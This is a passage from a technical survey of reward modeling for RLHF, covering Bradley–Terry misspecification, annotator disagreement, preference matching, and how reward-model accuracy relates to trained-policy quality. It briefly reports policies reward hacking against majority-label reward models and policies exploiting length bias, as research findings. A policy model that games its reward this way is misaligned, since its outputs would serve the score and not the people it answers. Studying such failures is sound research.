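Changing the labels made much more difference than changing the formula. On MultiPref, majority labels made the predictions worse than a constant 50%. Vote shares also produced smaller score gaps, as they should. But the HelpSteer3 model trained on vote shares still did worse than a constant 50%, perhaps because the Arena voters and their prompts differ from those in the training data. After training on MultiPref, majority labels did better than vote shares on RewardBench (a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.209), where items have clear right answers and overconfidence therefore hurts a model less.

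The labels also mattered under optimization. When Fang and colleagues trained a small policy against the MultiPref models, the majority-label model and the average-and-spread model soon led to reward hacking, while the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares held up better. However, a single-score reward model judged the policies, so the test didn't measure how well they served people who disagree.

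The average-and-spread model departs only modestly from Bradley–Terry. It always gives the response with the higher average better odds, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. A stronger test would collect perhaps ten labels on every pair among three or four responses to each prompt, then train the same network on one label per pair, on all ten and on the majority vote. Overfitting would make calibration much worse on new pairs than on training pairs, and should shrink with more data. The bias from majority voting would remain with more data but disappear with all ten labels. If a model trained on all ten labels still predicted the wrong odds, and a pairwise model trained on the same labels didn't, the formula would be the likely cause.

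Conflicting labels can also harm reward models in ways that calibration doesn't measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. Specifying in advance which preference each pair should follow helped prevent this, without any change to Bradley–Terry.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

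Michael Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict an average and a spread for each response's score and learn from the strength of preferences as well as their direction. A difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training matches the predicted probabilities of these outcomes to the annotators' labels. A second version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 and treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

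In the table, accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that a model predicts correctly. Detection is the chance that a model rates a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so random guessing would score 50%. For the Bradley–Terry models, a pair counts as more divisive when the gap between its two scores is smaller.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
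|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| DPL's original training method | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| New average-and-spread model | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

The new models detect disputes better than Bradley–Terry with little or no loss of accuracy, though 61.5% and 64.8% are still weak results. The improvement isn't due to their output format alone, because the average-and-spread model was also trained on ties and preference strengths, which the Bradley–Terry models were not, and the researchers tuned its detection rule on separate data. A Bradley–Terry model with a second output trained to predict disagreement might do as well.

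A model that outputs a distribution still needs labels that show the disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a distribution of ratings from pairs with one winner each. Its analysis shows that the training objective pushes the winner toward the top rating and the loser toward the bottom, so the model's prediction for a disputed pair with a single label would tend toward certainty, much as it does under Bradley–Terry.

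Votes on a single pair can't determine both the average gap between the responses and the spread around it, either. A 60/40 split fits an average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Fang and colleagues address this by also labeling individual responses as good, normal or bad, using an existing reward model or an AI judge. With MultiPref as the training data, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to between 78% and 82%, but accuracy on the human votes fell from 59.3% to 58.2% or 56.3%, depending on the variant. The extra labels may account for much of the gain on RewardBench, since the Bradley–Terry models in the comparison didn't have them.

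### From a divided vote to a one-sided policy

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model doesn't produce a policy that reflects the split. For two responses, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the optimal policy as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·p^(1/β),

where p is the share of people who prefer y. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the vote shares to the 10th or even the 100th power. If the starting model gives both responses equally often, the majority's response then gets this share of the outputs:

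| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Real training may stop well before the optimum, but the table shows why better calibration has limited value here. At β = 0.1, the exaggerated gap from five-person majority votes makes a policy give the majority's answer to a 60/40 question 99.95% of the time instead of 98.3%, a difference few users would notice.

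Dropping Bradley–Terry doesn't help either, because the Nash policy also favors the majority's answer. At β = 0.1 it gives that answer 73% of the time, the same rate as ordinary reward maximization at β = 0.4, where the pressure on the policy is comparable.

### Asking for the split itself

A developer who wants the policy to reflect a 60/40 split has to change the objective. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this goal preference matching. They replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety:

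maximize E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)].

The solution is π ∝ exp(r), so a score gap of 0.41 produces a 60/40 policy. This formula no longer includes the starting model, which removes that model's biases but also its tendency to produce fluent text. The method therefore applies the new term only to responses to which the starting model assigns reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

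The KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's predicted preference fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This measures agreement with the reward model rather than with people. With Llama 2 and β = 0.1, the closest match had the side effect of longer answers, which averaged 256 tokens compared with 131 for standard RLHF.

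Matching responses is also different from matching opinions. Suppose the 60% view has one natural wording and the 40% view has ten with equal scores. The formula then gives the majority view only 13% of the outputs, because each wording counts separately.

In later work on voting theory, Xiao and colleagues prove that preference matching is possible only if Bradley–Terry holds. For other populations they propose group preference matching, which divides people into groups whose preferences each fit Bradley–Terry, finds the matching policy for each group, and averages these policies, weighted by group size. When everyone has a complete ranking, the resulting policy doesn't depend on how the developer draws the groups, and it can be approximated by giving each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first.

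In the A/B/C population, that means answering A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. Exponentiating the fitted Bradley–Terry scores gives 39%, 49% and 13%. Misspecification therefore matters for this goal even without strong optimization. But a general preference model wouldn't be enough to fix it, because pairwise votes don't always reveal first choices. For example, votes split evenly on every pair both in the earlier population, divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and in a population where all six rankings are equally common. Yet group matching should never answer B in the first population and should answer B a third of the time in the second.

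*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims at a similar result with a set of reward functions, each used to train its own policy. For every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score the first higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs vote shares but not annotators' identities, and the paper proves that a small set of reward functions can accurately represent a diverse population.

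### Should a model answer in proportion to opinion?

The case for proportional answers is strongest when one model informs millions of people. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among three other policies. A model that recommends a higher minimum wage 99% of the time could make a narrow majority look like a consensus. Variety also helps in solving problems. If a geometry problem can be solved only by the less popular of two methods, a model that always tries the popular one will fail however many attempts it gets.

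For an individual user, though, a proportional policy makes the answer random. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, always answering A satisfies 60% of them, while answering in proportion satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice. The randomness is worse on safety questions, because a model that complies with a dangerous request 40% of the time has a 92% chance of complying at least once in five attempts.

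Proportional answers also reproduce mistakes. If 30% of annotators prefer a false statement because they didn't spot the error, a proportional model would make that statement 30% of the time, which few developers would want. Slocum and colleagues propose a method that can restore exact proportions by controlling variety and closeness to the starting model separately. In practice, it worked best at a setting between standard training and full proportionality. They suggest noisy labels may be one reason, since favoring the majority filters out random errors.

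The cause of a disagreement often suggests a better response. When people disagree about length or format, the model can follow the user's stated preference or infer one from their earlier behavior. When the prompt is ambiguous, it can ask what the user meant. On a moral or political question, it can set out the main views in one response, so that every reader sees them all instead of one picked at random. None of this requires a new preference formula, but annotators have to see such responses and prefer them.

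Current AI judges may discourage some of these options. Michael Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner on 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about the same as on agreed pairs (73%). On ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. AI judges may also favor one group of annotators. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

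Michael Zhang and colleagues then used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Models that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. Cautious models would then no longer be penalized for these responses, but developers would need a separate test of how their models handle disagreement.

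## Other sources of reward error and what fixing them gains

Better data and larger base models have raised reward-model accuracy several times as much as replacing the Bradley–Terry formula has. But accuracy doesn't reliably predict how good the trained policy will be, so a large benchmark gain can barely improve the policy, while a small one can still matter.

### Data and base models

When Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on RewardBench, moving the Bradley–Terry model from a 2B to an 8B base raised its score by 15.7 points. Switching from Bradley–Terry to the best GPM on the 8B base added 1.3. The 15.7-point gain reflects more than size, because the base also changed from Gemma to Llama 3.1, and the 2B baseline was weak. With the Bradley–Terry models that Huang and colleagues retrained, the same change of base model raised scores by 10.7 points on RewardBench and 14.2 on RewardBench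 2.

Malik and colleagues provide cleaner comparisons. They trained Bradley–Terry models on two public collections, Tulu (270,000 pairs) and Skywork (80,000 pairs), separately and together. For each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on both collections scored 1.5 to 8.8 points higher on RewardBench 2 than training on the better one alone. The largest gain was for Qwen 2.5 7B, and about 60% of it came from the small Ties domain. With both collections, moving from 8B to 70B added 3.3 points for Llama 3.1 Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu 3. These figures compare the best run for each combination of base model and data, so they partly reflect luck.

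The largest gain at a fixed size came from the Skywork team's second release, *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team's first 8B Llama model scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2, and its successor scores 84.1. For the second release, people and language models together filtered 40 million comparisons down to 26 million. The team reports that its 1.7B model beats the best earlier 70B model on average over seven benchmarks. Size still matters, since even the 4B version scores a point below one of the older 70B models on RewardBench 2.

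| Change | Gain on RewardBench 2 (points) |
|---|---|
| HRC in place of Bradley–Terry, 8B base | 0.9 |
| Two data collections in place of the better one | 1.5 to 8.8 |
| 70B base in place of 8B, same family | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in place of the raw version | 7.9 |
| Second Skywork 8B model in place of the first | 11.0 |

Some of these changes take more work than others. The second Skywork release used over 300 times as many pairs as the first, while HRC only adds a few outputs to the network's last layer. A developer could reasonably try HRC for a one-point gain and combine it with any of the other changes. But most of the possible improvement at that size doesn't require dropping the assumption, since the second Skywork model also gives each response a single score.

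### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

In best-of-n sampling, more accurate reward models usually pick better responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The link between reward model accuracy and policy performance was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO, the standard algorithm, to train an 8B policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine tasks. With suitable reward models, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, it finished at about 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained with DPO. Within that range, an extra point of accuracy would have made no visible difference. Compatibility between the reward model and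 the policy mattered more. The policy was a Tulu model, and it trained poorly with some of the highest-scoring reward models because they came from Llama Instruct, a different branch of the same family.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain part of this gap in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning depends on score differences between the responses the policy produces. If those responses get nearly equal scores, the policy receives almost no signal, even if the scores rank them correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

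To test this, they treated one existing reward model as the true reward and made a version of it that ranked every response correctly but poorly separated their scores. A Pythia 2.8B policy improved more slowly with this perfect ranker than with trained reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. For about the first two passes over the data, one of the trained models even worked better than the true reward. Accuracy mattered more later, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and may then fall.

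In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that some errors do no harm and others help.

Suppose a policy gives the best response 1% of the time and a mediocre one 30% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. All other responses get −1, so the average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of the analysis, a response's log-probability, before normalization, rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.44 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response's log-probability rises about 26 times as fast. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time.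 A reward model that wrongly scored that response −1 would prevent this. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have little effect.

A benchmark predicts policy quality better when it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a benchmark of personal preferences. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges had similar scores on three general benchmarks, but a policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose. So a benchmark of contested prompts might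 detect an advantage for general preference models that RewardBench 2 can't.

### Changing only the preference model

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, tested directly how much a better preference model could improve the trained policy. They relabeled HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant with an AI judge and used the same judge to evaluate the trained policies. This let them compare policies trained on the judge's exact preferences with policies trained on two learned approximations, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model. For each of the three, they trained Pythia 2.8B with three objectives and four KL penalties. The table gives win rates over the starting policy.

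| Source of preferences | HH-RLHF, average of 12 runs | HH-RLHF, best run | OpenAssistant, average of 12 runs | OpenAssistant, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 55.9% | 70.5% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Pairwise model | 57.8% | 69.9% | 58.2% | 65.1% |
| The judge itself | 51.7% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Even perfect knowledge of the judge's preferences gave no advantage, so a better preference model would not have helped much here. On HH-RLHF, the pairwise model predicted the judge's choices 3.8 points more accurately than Bradley–Terry, but its best policy was no better than Bradley–Terry's. How well each run had optimized its own objective did predict its win rate.

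This is some of the strongest evidence that misspecification is not the main bottleneck, but it comes from a small, old model and unstable training. Poor optimization can hide the harm from a poor preference model, so the choice of preference model could matter more to developers who can optimize much more reliably than Zhang and Ranganath did.

### Fresh comparisons and longer answers

Razin and colleagues also measured the value of comparing responses from the policy that the developer is about to train. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of the comparisons used that policy's responses.

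| Share of comparisons from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Increasing the share from zero to 75% gained 6.9 points on the responses that matter in training and lost 3.0 on the original dataset. On a benchmark of other models' responses, this useful change would have looked like a loss. A single reward function supplied all the labels, so the gain didn't come from correcting misspecification. With real preferences, fresh data could also correct misspecification, as in the A/B/C example. Razin and colleagues collected the new comparisons only once, before training, so their experiment doesn't show what repeated collection would add.

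Response length is another source of error that can outweigh the choice of preference model. In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of trained policies, correcting for length reversed the GPM's lead over Bradley–Terry.

Larger reward models seem less prone to rewarding length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. With a 7B reward model, the policy improved on Arena-Hard mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72B one, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy scored highest after a correction for style. It also scored around 3% higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while results on code differed by less than 1%. Because this comparison varies the size of the reward model, it doesn't show how much removing length bias from a model of fixed size would gain.

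### Reward models that reason before judging

A language model can write out an assessment of a response before scoring it. This doesn't require giving up the single score. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have the model write its reasoning about one response at a time and then answer a question such as "Is this response good?". If the average probability of "Yes" over possible lines of reasoning is q_A for response A and q_B for response B, the predicted preference for A is

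q_A/(q_A + q_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log q as the score. Training adjusts both the reasoning and the final answer to make the observed human choices more probable. The results below are accuracies for Llama 3.2 3B on three test sets.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
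| Bradley–Terry with reasoning written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning trained with the Bradley–Terry likelihood | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Each test set has only 784 to 1,000 pairs, so the 1.3-point gain on helpfulness and harmlessness could be chance, but the 4.4-point gain in mathematics probably isn't. Preference cycles are unlikely in mathematics, so that gain probably comes from checking the work.

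The more common method shows the model both responses and rewards it for naming the preferred one. Feng and colleagues found that judges trained this way did worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, such a judge scored 53.7% in mathematics, compared with 85.4% for their own method. They skipped the supervised training that usually comes first, which may have hurt the judge's score, but a published judge that had received this training scored only 55.0%. A pairwise model without reasoning also did worse than Bradley–Terry on instruction following and mathematics. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the pairwise model was 8 points better than Bradley–Terry on reasoning, so the benefit of reading both responses depends on the training setup.

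### A correction that keeps the single score

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and try to estimate it more precisely. Their method, VRPO, first trains a more flexible auxiliary model, such as a GPM, on the comparisons. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model by minimizing a loss with three terms:

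1. the usual loss on the human labels;
2. minus the expected loss on the same pairs if the auxiliary model's probabilities were true;
3. plus the expected loss, calculated the same way, on new pairs sampled from the starting model.

If the labeled pairs also came from the starting model, the last two terms cancel on average. In a finite dataset, they correct for chance variation in which pairs the annotators saw.

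That chance matters in large datasets only when the model is misspecified, because otherwise the fitted scores don't depend on the mix of pairs. In the A/B/C example, a sample with too many A-B comparisons moves the scores toward A.

Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO reduces this sampling noise if the auxiliary model is accurate and the developer knows the starting policy. The trained policy then gets closer, on average, to the best achievable reward. But the remaining gap includes a misspecification term that VRPO doesn't change. Even with unlimited data, VRPO would still score B about 0.22 above A. They also prove that the effect of an error in either the auxiliary model or the assumed starting policy disappears as data grows, provided the other is correct. This "double robustness" result holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is correctly specified.

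VRPO improved on DPO by a large margin on HH-RLHF prompts and modestly on summaries of Reddit posts. On the HH-RLHF prompts, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the policy and a GPM as the auxiliary model, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78–81% of the time.

Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that the large gain came from handling misspecification. In a task of writing positive movie reviews, simulated annotators followed Bradley–Terry exactly. VRPO still beat DPO, even when the auxiliary model was built from DPO's reward estimates, although in theory the two should have performed about equally. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. VRPO also trains on extra sampled responses, which may help for reasons unrelated to the preference formula. Repeating the HH-RLHF experiment with a Bradley–Terry auxiliary model would show how much the GPM contributed.

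### What developers use now

Recent company research describes several kinds of reward in use but not how much training relies on each. NVIDIA still used trained reward models for RLHF in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call Bradley–Terry the most commonly used statistical model of preferences. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) write in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning on preference labels has become the mainstream way to train AI judges that explain their verdicts. They contrast these judges with rule-based checkers, which work only where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code.

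We can't tell from these researchers' descriptions of their field what share of training at the leading developers uses Bradley–Terry reward models, checkable answers, written rubrics or AI judges. The categories also overlap. For example, GPT-4o labeled the Tulu comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on them learns an AI judge's preferences.

### Do judges and rubrics remove the single score?

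An AI judge that rates each response from 1 to 10 can't represent a cycle, because it still gives each response a single score. A judge that compares pairs can, but standard reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. An obvious choice is the response's average win rate against other samples from the policy, which is a Borda score. In the A/B/C example, with all three responses equally common, this score would rank B first even if the judge's preference probabilities were all correct.

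Training a judge only to name the preferred response pushes it toward always siding with the majority, because that matches the most labels. Like majority-vote labels, an ideal judge's verdicts would put A first in the example but would not show how large each majority was. A developer who replaces a Bradley–Terry model with such a judge may therefore unintentionally switch from Borda count to majority rule.

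The judge's written reasons don't guarantee a sound verdict either. Wang and colleagues found that 20–30% of correct verdicts from leading judges came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human annotator's main points, so some may have contained valid points that the annotator left out. Rewarding judges for matching human critiques as well as human choices made their verdicts more accurate.

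A rubric lists criteria, and a response's score is usually the sum of the points for those it meets. Each response still gets a single score, as in a Bradley–Terry model, but the rubric's author sets the trade-offs that the model would infer from people's choices. If accuracy is worth two points and brevity one, an accurate long answer scores higher than an inaccurate short one for every user. Fixed weights also rule out the cycles that Zhang and colleagues constructed by changing the criterion between comparisons. People who would weigh the criteria differently still disagree, but the data no longer show it.

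How a rubric combines its criteria can matter even when nobody disagrees about them. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, partial credit sometimes taught the policy only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

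A single score does the least harm when a program can check the answer, because almost everyone prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, scoring with a rubric makes the single score a decision by the developer instead of a claim about how people choose. Other people can read and challenge a rubric more easily than the weights in a reward model.
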